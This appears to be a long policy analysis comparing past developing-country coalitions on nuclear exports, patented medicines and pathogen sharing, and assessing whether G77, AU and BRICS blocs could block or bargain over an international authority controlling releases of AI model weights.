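The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty and no connection to a universal body. Governments that bought nuclear technology had no part in writing the guidelines, and the suppliers did not need their votes.

Developing countries objected that this broke the bargain in Article IV. They had accepted inspections and given up nuclear weapons, and a few exporters had then added conditions that were not in the treaty. They also pointed out that the treaty requires all its parties to facilitate exchange and promises the right to peaceful use "without discrimination." Many wanted export rules to be negotiated in a forum open to every party.

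Suppliers replied that the right applies only to countries that keep their promise not to seek weapons, and that the treaty also requires safeguards on exports. The text partly supports them, because a duty to facilitate exchange does not oblige any particular country to sell any particular machine. Developing countries have a better case when a supplier claims that an NPT member may not build its own enrichment plant under inspection. Iran has argued for decades that it has the right to do so.

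The coalition included most of the developing countries in the NPT, working mainly through the Non-Aligned Movement, which overlaps heavily with the G77. It had a good legal argument but almost no leverage. Its members had little that the suppliers needed, and they would have lost what nuclear trade they had if they left the treaty. A committee of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, spent most of the 1980s trying to agree on principles for reliable supply and failed. A UN conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1987 also ended without agreement.

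Meanwhile, some of the critics became suppliers. Argentina had sold research reactors to other developing countries by the time it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1994. South Africa joined in 1995, Brazil in 1996 and China in 2004. Counting Russia, four BRICS members now belong. In 1992 the group's members agreed among themselves to require buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities as a condition for major exports. NPT members endorsed the same condition in 1995, which made it the general standard.

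India began negotiating nuclear cooperation with the United States in 2005, and in September 2008 the suppliers agreed to exempt it from the 1992 condition, even though it had nuclear weapons and had not signed the NPT. In exchange, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection and repeated its pledge not to test. The suppliers decide by consensus, so any of them could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted at first but agreed under American pressure.

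India could now buy reactors and uranium abroad, which removed most of its practical reason to campaign for better terms for everyone else. Countries that had given up weapons decades earlier received no comparable concession, and some complained that the suppliers had rewarded India for staying outside the treaty. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, saying that an older agreement covered them. In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets the rules for nuclear exports. China, a fellow BRICS member, was the main country to oppose the application and has kept India out.

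This history is the least encouraging of the four for the G77, because it suggests how a release authority might begin without a UN vote. A few governments with leading AI companies could agree on common rules for publishing model weights, invite others to adopt them and reward important countries with exemptions.

### Patented medicines

Since 1995, the TRIPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has required most members to grant patents on medicines. A government can still issue a compulsory license, which lets another company make a patented drug without the owner's consent. But in the late 1990s, governments that tried to use such exceptions risked trade pressure from the United States and lawsuits from drug companies.

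AIDS made the dispute urgent. A year's treatment with patented drugs cost more than $10,000. In early 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination for $350 a year. At the time, 39 drug companies were suing South Africa over a law that would make cheaper medicines easier to obtain. They dropped the case that April after protests around the world. In *“Rights” and wrongs*, Lisa Forman (2008) argues that the lawsuit and the public anger about it transformed global approaches to AIDS treatment in sub-Saharan Africa.

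The WTO's African Group, Brazil, India and other developing countries demanded a declaration that nothing in TRIPS would prevent governments from protecting public health. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WTO Declaration on TRIPS and Health*, an activist account, describes an African-led bloc of more than 80 countries, a majority of the WTO's members. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Switzerland tried to divide the bloc.

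The bloc had leverage at the WTO's November 2001 meeting in Doha because the United States and the EU badly wanted to begin a new round of trade talks there, after an attempt in Seattle had collapsed two years earlier. The WTO decides by consensus, so developing countries could block the round.

Odell and Sell (2009), in *Reframing the issue*, ask how a coalition "lacking obvious power" made significant gains against powerful companies and their home governments. The first of their two main reasons is that the coalition and allied campaigners changed what the argument was about. Drug companies had presented generic copies as a form of theft, but the coalition presented patents as an obstacle to keeping people alive, and Western newspapers increasingly covered the dispute in those terms. That made it politically damaging for American and European politicians to keep threatening poor countries.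 *A Needle in a Haystack?*, an article on the later dispute over COVID-19 vaccines, adds that the 2001 coalition used the language of human rights inside and outside the WTO.

American officials also undermined their own position in October 2001. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, the officials threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro to get a lower price.

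Odell and Sell's second reason is that the coalition did not break up. The United States offered the poorest countries more time before they had to protect drug patents, and offered sub-Saharan African countries a temporary promise not to bring WTO cases over AIDS medicines. Brazil and India would have gained nothing from these offers. If the African countries had accepted them as a full settlement, the coalition would have shrunk to a much smaller group of middle-income countries with drug industries to promote.

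The African countries stayed, partly because the offer was worth less than it seemed. Most of them had no factories that could make the drugs and needed Indian and Brazilian companies to be free to produce generics, so a concession for Africa alone would have given them rights they could not easily use. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, in the *Journal of International Economic Law*, similarly concludes that developing countries avoided being outmaneuvered by forming a coalition and keeping it together throughout the talks.

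On November 14, ministers agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health. They confirmed that each government may decide when to issue compulsory licenses, and gave the poorest countries until 2016 to start protecting drug patents. The coalition had wanted "shall," the usual word for a legal obligation, but rich countries blocked binding language, which the activist account treats as a loss. The declaration mostly confirmed rights that governments already had, but it made punishing them for using those rights politically harder.

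The Doha declaration did less to change how often governments used the TRIPS safeguards. In 2003 the WTO created a procedure for making generics under a compulsory license and exporting them to countries without factories. In its first years only Canada exported under it, sending AIDS drugs to Rwanda. *The Promise of Doha*, by the South African legal group SECTION27, found that sixteen years after the declaration governments still used the safeguards infrequently and mainly for HIV medicines. Measuring use this way understates the safeguards' effect a little, since a credible threat to issue a license can lower a price without one being issued.

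The next attempt was less successful. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. Members agreed on a waiver after nearly two years. *Intellectual Property and the Politics of Public Good in COVID-19*, an analysis of the talks, describes it as narrow and says it did little for access to vaccines. The coalition was again large and public sympathy was strong, but this time it was asking for a change to the rules, and the WTO's practice of deciding by consensus helped the countries that wanted no change. The coalition also had no new trade round to block. Even a full waiver would not have obliged companies to share the know-how needed to make complex vaccines.

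### Pathogens and vaccines

Vaccine makers need samples of a new virus or bacterium, or at least its genetic sequence. Developing countries have often supplied these and then been among the last to get the vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with a framework under which companies that use such samples provide money and a share of their products. The framework covers only influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic.

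Developing countries wanted something similar for other dangerous pathogens in the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on May 20, 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding. The United States took no part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

The agreement promises a system for pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), but governments left its details for an annex. Sassmannshausen and Cullinan (2026) report in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* that manufacturers would donate at least 10% of relevant products during a pandemic or another international health emergency, and reserve another 10% for WHO at cost. According to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, the whole agreement will open for signature only once governments have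 adopted the annex.

The Africa Group and the Group for Equity lead the developing countries' side. The Group for Equity's 33 members include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, according to Linde Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing from a German political foundation. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, mostly from these two groups, submitted draft contracts that would require companies to commit to sharing benefits before receiving a pathogen. The countries also wanted companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to other manufacturers.

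The coalition has stayed together well. In *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, Kerry Cullinan (2026) reports that on September 14, 2026, African, Asian, Middle Eastern and Caribbean speakers all pressed for legal certainty, and most of them explicitly wanted contracts. Pakistan's delegate said voluntary contributions or goodwill could not replace the link between access and benefits. Indonesia rejected the complaint that this was "transactional," saying there was nothing unusual in wanting to know what each side had committed to.

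The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained that the annex was holding the whole agreement "hostage." EU governments and other industrial countries fear that contracts covering every user from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage others to get pathogens elsewhere.

Buder's comparison suggests that the Africa Group and the EU disagree less about contracts than their speeches imply. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of samples and raw data in a network of national and regional institutions. The EU wants to connect existing laboratories and databases, with several routes of access. Both proposals include legally binding contracts and identifiers for tracing a sample and its sequence to their origin. They differ on where the data would be stored, who could download it and when a user's obligations would begin.

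In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing note for negotiators, James Love (2026) raises the more fundamental objection that tying benefits to access gives developing countries unreliable bargaining power, because other countries can share the same pathogens. Proving which sample or sequence a company used may also be impractical. Love would instead impose benefit-sharing obligations when governments authorize and buy the finished products, because manufacturers cannot avoid that stage.

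The first part of this argument is persuasive. A virus that crosses a border soon has more than one possible supplier, and anyone can copy a sequence once a laboratory has posted it. In late 2025 the United States also began asking African governments for direct access to samples under bilateral health aid agreements, which bypasses the WHO system. Love's alternative also has a weakness, because rich countries have the most lucrative drug markets and their governments would have to use that market power to benefit poorer countries.

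In late 2026 the annex is still unfinished. Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. Buder notes that they also expressly told negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO," which is the coalition's clearest gain so far. The South Centre (2026) credited developing countries with "remarkable unity" and argued that the talks could have ended sooner if negotiators had worked from those countries' proposals. In June, WHO's leadership and Brazil's government asked G7, G20 and BRICS leaders in an open letter to help finish the annex (allAfrica, *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations*, 2026).

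In the September round, negotiators still had to deal with basic questions, including what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases would take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) adds that nine rounds had produced no agreement and that more will follow in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments reaffirmed the current target, the World Health Assembly of May 2027.

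Delay also hurts the coalition. Sassmannshausen and Cullinan note that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had an exceptionally fast Ebola outbreak in September 2026, when none of the promised donations were in force.

### When the coalitions held and when they split

| Negotiation | Main leverage | Unity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | Numbers, and a treaty that also covered navigation | Held until 1982, then gave way to gain universal membership | An authority, but no mandatory technology transfer |
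| Nuclear exports | A legal argument from Article IV | Several members became suppliers, and India got an exemption | Suppliers kept control of the rules |
| Medicines, 2001 | Consent to a new trade round | Held against separate offers | A political declaration that governments have used little |
| Pathogens, since 2025 | Samples, and the unfinished annex | Holding | A mandate for binding contracts, but no agreement yet |

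The coalition was large in every one of these negotiations, so the results depended much more on whether the other side needed its consent than on its size. In 2001 the United States and the EU could not launch their trade round without that consent. The nuclear suppliers did not need it because they could write rules in a private meeting, and the industrial states could wait for better terms on the seabed because nobody was mining it. Consensus rules helped the coalition only when the rich countries wanted a decision.

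The coalitions were also more likely to stay united when their members needed one another. African countries needed medicines from Indian drug makers, which wanted to sell to them. Nuclear technology weakened unity among developing countries, because those that learned to build reactors or enrich uranium had less reason to demand open trade and more reason to join the countries restricting it.

Separate offers to individual members worked when they met a member's main need. India's exemption from the nuclear rules met its need almost completely, while the American offer to Africa in 2001 did not solve the problem of supply. Public opinion in rich countries helped in the medicines case, but sympathy was also strong during COVID-19 and the coalition still got little. Public opinion probably helps most when the other side can grant the request without giving anything up immediately, such as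 by promising not to punish a government for using a right it already has.

Even the successful coalitions struggled to turn written commitments into goods. A drug license is of little use without a factory to make the drug. Article 144 of the Law of the Sea Convention still requires the International Seabed Authority to promote technology transfer, but developing countries have not gained a mining industry from it. Four cases cannot prove a general rule, but they suggest that a government offered "access" to AI should ask who is obliged to provide it and what happens if they refuse.

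### Where the comparison with AI fails

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, whereas the owner of a reactor or a mining ship can refuse each sale, and every dose of a drug has to be made in a factory. Developing countries already have a large part of the technology in published models, so they need to bargain only over future models, chips and know-how.

Copying also makes a suppliers' club harder to run. The nuclear suppliers managed for decades without China because an outsider can build only so many reactors a year, but one company that publishes a capable model can supply the whole world within days. A group of governments that wanted to control releases would therefore need every country with a leading developer to join, including China from the start. It would have less need for the consent of countries that cannot train such models, although those countries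 could still host copies.

Coalition members have little of their own to withhold in return. Pathogen sequences are the closest parallel to model weights, because both are information that anyone can pass on. Love's doubts about leverage also apply to most data that developing countries might offer AI companies. The older precedents still apply to chips, which are scarce physical goods from a handful of suppliers, and American licensing of chips already resembles nuclear export control.

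Some members of an AI coalition, such as China, India and the United Arab Emirates, also supply AI models, but this does not necessarily divide the coalition. India's generic drug makers strengthened the 2001 coalition on medicines, and China and India belong to the Group for Equity even though both make vaccines.

As long as Chinese companies publish their best AI models, China resembles India in 2001, a supplier whose interests match those of its customers. If Beijing restricts the strongest models, China will be closer to the countries that joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group once they had their own technology to protect, and the poorer members could lose both their main supplier and their most powerful negotiator.

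The moral argument would also be harder to win. In 2001, nobody could plausibly claim that cheap AIDS drugs in Zambia endangered people in Ohio, but opponents of open weights can point to biological weapons and cyberattacks, which could hurt people anywhere, including in the countries asking for access. A campaign like the one for AIDS drugs could present open weights as a matter of health and development, but supporters of a release authority could also cite health and development to argue for keeping the most dangerous models private.

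## Whether the blocs could block or bargain over a release authority

Developing countries' influence over a release authority would depend on what its founders needed from them. These countries could try to prevent the authority's creation, block its decisions, or make it ineffective by staying out. A large bloc of votes is most useful for preventing the authority's creation and least useful for undermining it by staying out, which a single well-placed country might manage alone.

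The blocs' ability to block or bargain depends just as much on the authority's design. Governments could create the authority through a treaty open to all states, give it a small board like the IAEA's, obtain a mandate from the UN Security Council, or limit it to a club of states that host leading developers.

### The arithmetic of a UN vote

Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, according to a United Nations legal opinion. If all 193 members voted, a proposal would need 129 votes to pass, so 65 votes against would defeat it.

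A united G77 could pass or block a resolution that needs a two-thirds majority on its own. It has 134 members, but Palestine is a UN observer without a vote, which leaves 133. If all 60 other countries opposed the group, it could still pass a resolution if up to four of its members switched sides or up to 13 abstained. It could still block one if up to 68 members, about half the group, joined the other side.

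The AU and BRICS together would have 62 votes, three short of the 65 needed to block. The AU has 54 members in the UN (all but the Sahrawi Republic), and BRICS has eight members outside Africa, including Saudi Arabia. The eight BRICS partner countries outside Africa would bring the total to 70.

Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, members that abstain count as not voting. In practice, a proposal needs two votes in favor for every vote against. A member that abstains or stays away therefore helps the side it would have voted against.

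| Who votes against | Result if everyone else votes in favor | Supporters who would have to abstain or stay away to block it |
|---|---|---|
| The G77's 133 voting members | Blocked, 60 to 133 | None |
| AU, BRICS and BRICS partner countries | Blocked, 123 to 70 | None |
| AU and BRICS | Passed, 131 to 62 | 8 |
| AU and BRICS, but ten members abstain | Passed, 131 to 52 | 28 |
| AU and BRICS, but ten members vote in favor | Passed, 141 to 52 | 38 |
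| The 37 known WAICO signatories | Passed, 156 to 37 | 83 |

Turnout could change these results a great deal. Only 119 countries voted for or against the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026. At that turnout, 40 votes against would have blocked a two-thirds decision, and African countries could have cast all 40 if three-quarters of them had turned up and voted against.

The two-thirds rule would not always apply, however. The Charter requires two-thirds for important questions, which include peace and security and the UN budget, but the Assembly decides most other matters by simple majority. If it treated a release authority as a question of technology or development, 97 votes would always be enough to pass it, and the AU and BRICS would have far too few votes to stop it. Their best opportunity would probably come later, when the Assembly had to approve money for the authority.

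### A treaty open to all states

Governments usually negotiate a treaty of this kind at a special conference. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts the text by two-thirds of the states present and voting unless they agree on another rule, so more than a third of those states can block it. A united G77 could insist on funding, access and a narrow definition of dangerous models, or block the treaty altogether.

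A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so the G77 could adopt a generous AI treaty and the United States could ignore it. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Blocking a text might not stop it either, since the countries that wanted it could sign it among themselves.

The drafters could give a few countries much more power by making the treaty depend on their ratification. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 names 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect. It is still not in force because several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it. A similar list for AI would have to include China and might include India and the United Arab Emirates, but hardly any other G77 members.

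Once the treaty was in force, the parties' influence over decisions would depend on the voting rule. If each country had one vote, developing countries could outvote everyone else. The industrial states rejected that rule for seabed mining and would presumably reject it again.

### A board like the IAEA's

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, mostly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 by region. Most decisions need a simple majority, or 18 votes if everyone takes part. The budget needs two-thirds, so 12 members can block it. Developing countries usually have about half the seats.

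The blocs would have their best chance of stopping an authority's decisions on a board like this, but they would need to agree, and the IAEA's history suggests that would be difficult. In February 2006 its board voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Russia, all now in BRICS with Iran, voted in favor, while Indonesia and South Africa, also now members, abstained.

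Blocking decisions would help supporters of open models only if developers were free to publish unless the board objected. If developers needed the board's approval, blocking decisions would keep more models private. The default rule might therefore matter more to the G77 than a few extra seats. The seabed negotiators understood this when they made approval of mining plans nearly automatic.

The founders of a release authority might not offer developing countries many seats. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of an existing network of government AI safety institutes. Kenya and Singapore were the only G77 members among that network's founders. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of US allies than to include China.

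A "Secure Chips Agreement" would support the agency by preventing countries that it had not found compliant from importing large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. According to Belfield, only a small group would need to participate actively, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. None of these belongs to BRICS, the G77 or the AU. New generations of chips also replace old ones so quickly that a country could not stockpile enough to hold out for long.

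This plan is probably the most realistic way to pressure governments that want to build large data centers. Its weakness is that it controls chips rather than the publication of models. Belfield acknowledges that it assumes computing power will keep driving progress in AI, but Chinese companies have published strong models despite restrictions on their chips.

### A mandate from the Security Council

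The Security Council could bind countries that had never agreed to an authority, because all UN members must carry out its decisions. In 2004 it similarly ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

Non-procedural decisions of the UN Security Council require the concurring votes of its five permanent members, according to a UN review of the Council's practice. China or Russia could therefore block a mandate without the blocs' help. The United States could also block one, and currently seems more likely to do so than either of them.

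Developing countries could also block a mandate without a veto. A decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes. Africa has three of the elected seats, Asia-Pacific has two, and Latin America and the Caribbean has two. If all seven of those countries withheld their votes, the other eight members would be one vote short. But all seven would have to act together, and one of the Asia-Pacific seats is sometimes held by Japan, which is not a developing country.

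The blocs' power over an existing authority would depend on how the Council wrote the mandate. Its sanctions committees work by consensus, so in a similar committee on AI, any of the 15 members could hold up a decision. If the mandate had an end date, any permanent member could veto its renewal, as Russia did in March 2024 with the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. If it had no end date, the United States could veto any attempt by China to end it.

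### A club of states with leading developers

A club needs only its own members' consent. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would have to agree on all active decisions of the Executive Council. The council's members would also pay the regular budget, so countries outside it could not pressure the organization by withholding contributions.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on when such limits should end, assumes that NATO's members and China sign an agreement, while states with much less ability to develop frontier AI may stay out. This is a modelling assumption, not a forecast, but an agreement with only those signatories would leave out most of the developing world, including every BRICS member except China and the whole of the AU.

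Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September the United States and China agreed on regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, without making clear which incidents would count. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports another understanding in November.

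None of this comes close to controlling model releases. At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But the two governments did not need the G77's approval for what they agreed on, and would not need it for a stronger agreement.

Countries outside a club could still weaken it over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, an American-Chinese halt would last perhaps a couple of years before the next most advanced developer caught up. They expect nearly all countries to join, under economic sanctions if necessary, and propose that the coalition disrupt dangerous projects elsewhere as a last resort. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes another plan, in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

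| Design | Stopping its creation | Stopping its decisions | Making it ineffective from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty open to all states | A united G77 could block the text, but others could sign it separately | Easy with one vote per country, harder if industrial states get a veto | China could, and so could a country that hosted banned models |
| Board like the IAEA's | Difficult if US allies begin alone | The blocs' best chance, if they agree | Possible, but costly if members control the supply of chips |
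| Security Council mandate | China or Russia could, or seven elected members together | Possible in a consensus committee or at renewal | Illegal, though enforcement could be weak |
| Club of states with developers | Only China could, by refusing to join | Not without a seat | China could at once, others slowly or by hosting models |

### What the blocs could withhold

The easiest thing for the blocs to withhold is their approval. Belfield expects critics to say that an agreement on chips, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. Such criticism would embarrass China, which presents itself as a defender of the Global South, and European governments that want the UN to endorse new institutions. It would have much less effect on a US administration that already rejects global governance of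 AI.

Some developing countries could also use their markets as leverage by requiring foreign companies to provide weights, or at least guaranteed access, before selling AI services there. The European Union's large market allows it to set conditions for AI companies. Stan notes that its AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risks, and that it has been enforceable with fines since August 2026. India might be able to impose similar conditions. If a smaller country tried, the companies would probably leave and its own businesses would lose a useful product.

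Refusing to enforce a release authority's rules would be more effective for some countries than for others. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, national police and intelligence agencies would help find AI chips, so cooperation from the United Arab Emirates, India or Malaysia would be valuable. Most African governments have few advanced chips to inspect, so their refusal would do little to weaken enforcement.

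A small country could make the most difference by letting people store and distribute model weights that the authority had banned. This would require storage and a good internet connection rather than thousands of chips. Unity would hardly matter, because one such country might be enough to supply the rest of the world even if the other 192 governments obeyed the rules.

But a host can distribute only what someone else has trained and released or leaked. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most of the host's citizens would get little direct use from them. The government would risk losing chips, trade and aid, so it would need either a very good reason to continue or protection from a powerful country such as China.

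### What China could do alone and what the others add

China alone could defeat most of these designs. It could veto a Security Council mandate, refuse to sign a treaty or decline to join a club. In each case, Chinese companies could keep publishing models that people everywhere would download.

Webster argues that Beijing could certainly stop these releases, by law or otherwise, so it must not have considered the risks of recent models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 unacceptable. He says openness serves China by bringing its technology into workflows around the world, attracting investors and staff to start-ups, and possibly winning customers for Chinese cloud services. It also helps companies that lack the chips to both serve many users and train their next model. China would have these reasons for openness even if the G77 did not exist.

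For the same reason, China could change its policy without regard to the G77. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that some analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. Nine days later, in his Shanghai speech on open source, Xi also called for security and "controllability." Webster takes this as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance openness with security. He doubts that fear of political dissent would lead it to close models, but thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might.

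Support from the other members of the blocs would make it easier for China to reject a release authority, because Beijing could present its refusal as a defense of poorer countries rather than of Alibaba's business. They could also make it embarrassing for China to accept one, since an agreement with Washington to withhold the best models would look like a betrayal of what Xi offered in New Delhi. That might be their most useful contribution, although embarrassment alone would probably not stop Beijing from agreeing if it thought a model threatened Chinese security.

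Without China, the G77 would still have 132 votes in the General Assembly, and Russia would still have its veto in the Security Council. The blocs could block UN decisions almost as well as before, but they could not keep supplying the world with new open-weight models near the frontier. India and the Emirates would continue to publish smaller models, and everybody could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but these would slowly become outdated.

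### Whether researchers expect the blocs to act together

In the most detailed recent assessment, *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), Cai and Guan of Fudan University in Shanghai conclude that the Global South is "unlikely to coalesce into a unified AI governance bloc." They argue that its countries differ too much in capability, depend on different foreign suppliers, and want different things from regulation.

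Cai and Guan sort the countries into four types. Most AU members put development first, Southeast Asian countries try to balance outside rules, small island states depend heavily on international organizations, and India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia want to shape their own rules. Cai and Guan doubt that this last group can automatically claim to represent the South, because its members also compete for national advantage. That is a serious problem for the blocs, because these countries have the most to offer in a negotiation.

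The judgment is more convincing because it comes from a Chinese university, which might be expected to support Beijing's idea of a united Global South. But the study covers only about 22 countries and treats China as a separate power, so its conclusion does not settle how a coalition that includes China would behave.

Recent work on BRICS in general also finds weaknesses in the bloc. *BRICS, China and Russia* (2026), from the Singapore research institute EAI, says the bloc is less coherent because Brazil, India and South Africa insist on strategic autonomy. Raja Mohan's *India's BRICS Challenge* (2026), written after the foreign ministers' failed meeting in May, describes "deepening internal contradictions." The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that BRICS has no defined rules for admitting members and that its New Development Bank lacks capital. None of the three is mainly about AI, and member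 countries could still agree on model weights while disagreeing about Iran.

Supporters tend to describe what BRICS could become. In *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026) see the bloc developing an alternative to the European and Californian approaches to AI regulation. ORF America's *Bridging the AI Divide* recommends shared principles and a computing hub where members would develop AI models together. Khalid's (2026) commentary *Before Trump Meets Xi, Look at What China Just Gave BRICS* contrasts China's readiness to share with America's attempt to hold on to its better technology.

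These arguments show that the members have a common interest in cheaper access, but not that they would make sacrifices for it. ORF America expects the New Development Bank, which the Carnegie Endowment considers short of capital, to help pay for the computing hub. China's generosity has not persuaded everyone. Stan reports that Xi used the New Delhi summit to invite BRICS members into WAICO, but the organization had gained at most one signatory by November.

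Cai and Guan expect partial cooperation among developing countries. They think these countries can repeatedly take the same position on a few practical subjects, including affordable computing power, local-language data and open models, while choosing whichever forum suits them. They admit that most of this cooperation has not gone beyond declarations and working groups. That level of cooperation would be enough to demand better terms from a release authority, since this requires only a short list of shared requests. But the countries probably could not hold out against an authority for years while its sponsors offered chips and money to individual members.

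### A plausible bargain

In a realistic bargain, developing countries would accept limits on a small number of models in exchange for things they cannot download. The authority would examine only the most capable models, and developers could publish the rest freely, much as the EU reserves its strictest rules for models with systemic risks. Persuading the blocs to accept a low threshold would be very hard, because it would cover models that Indian and Emirati developers already publish.

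Developing countries would also want the limits to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a ceiling on training compute that rises once a condition is met. A similar clause could release the weights of a restricted model after a fixed period, or once defenses against its misuse had improved. Without one, a restriction meant to be temporary might last until the United States and China both agreed to lift it.

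In return, members would get access to the restricted models on equal terms. Regional data centers could host the weights on guarded servers, and no government could cut off a member without a decision by the authority's board. Members would also be allowed to buy advanced chips, as in Belfield's plan, which would most benefit countries that can afford large data centers. Poorer members would also need money for electricity, equipment and staff.

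The sums need not be enormous by the industry's standards. Cai and Guan cite private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. A 0.5% charge on that investment would have raised about $1.4 billion from the United States and $62 million from China. Americans would pay nearly all of it, although these figures leave out Chinese state spending. An American president would have trouble defending this arrangement in Congress, so a fixed contribution from each leading developer might be easier to agree on.

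The order in which the two sides deliver would be the hardest part to negotiate. Companies could stop publishing weights on the day the agreement took effect, but building data centers and training engineers would take years. If the money then failed to arrive, most developing countries would have no frontier models of their own to publish in retaliation and would have to rely on China to publish its models instead. They would be wise to ask for part of the money in advance and for enforceable contracts with the developers, as the Africa Group is doing in the pathogen talks.

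### Who might defect first

The United Arab Emirates would probably be the first to leave a coalition that opposed a release authority. Washington can meet Emirati needs quickly, and the UAE's largest AI company has approval to buy American chips only until April 2027. Saudi Arabia might follow if it were offered the same terms.

Some of the poorest countries might settle for money for computing centers, which Africa's own AI funds have hardly provided. The coalition would lose their votes, but the supply of models would barely change. India would take longer to win over because it wants influence over the rules as well as access. An exemption like the one it received from the Nuclear Suppliers Group might satisfy it.

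China's defection would do far more damage than any of these, and Beijing could defect without an offer from anyone by closing its best models. The main obstacles to a club would then be mutual distrust and Washington's dislike of international bodies. The other countries could still ask for access and money, but Washington and Beijing would no longer need their agreement.
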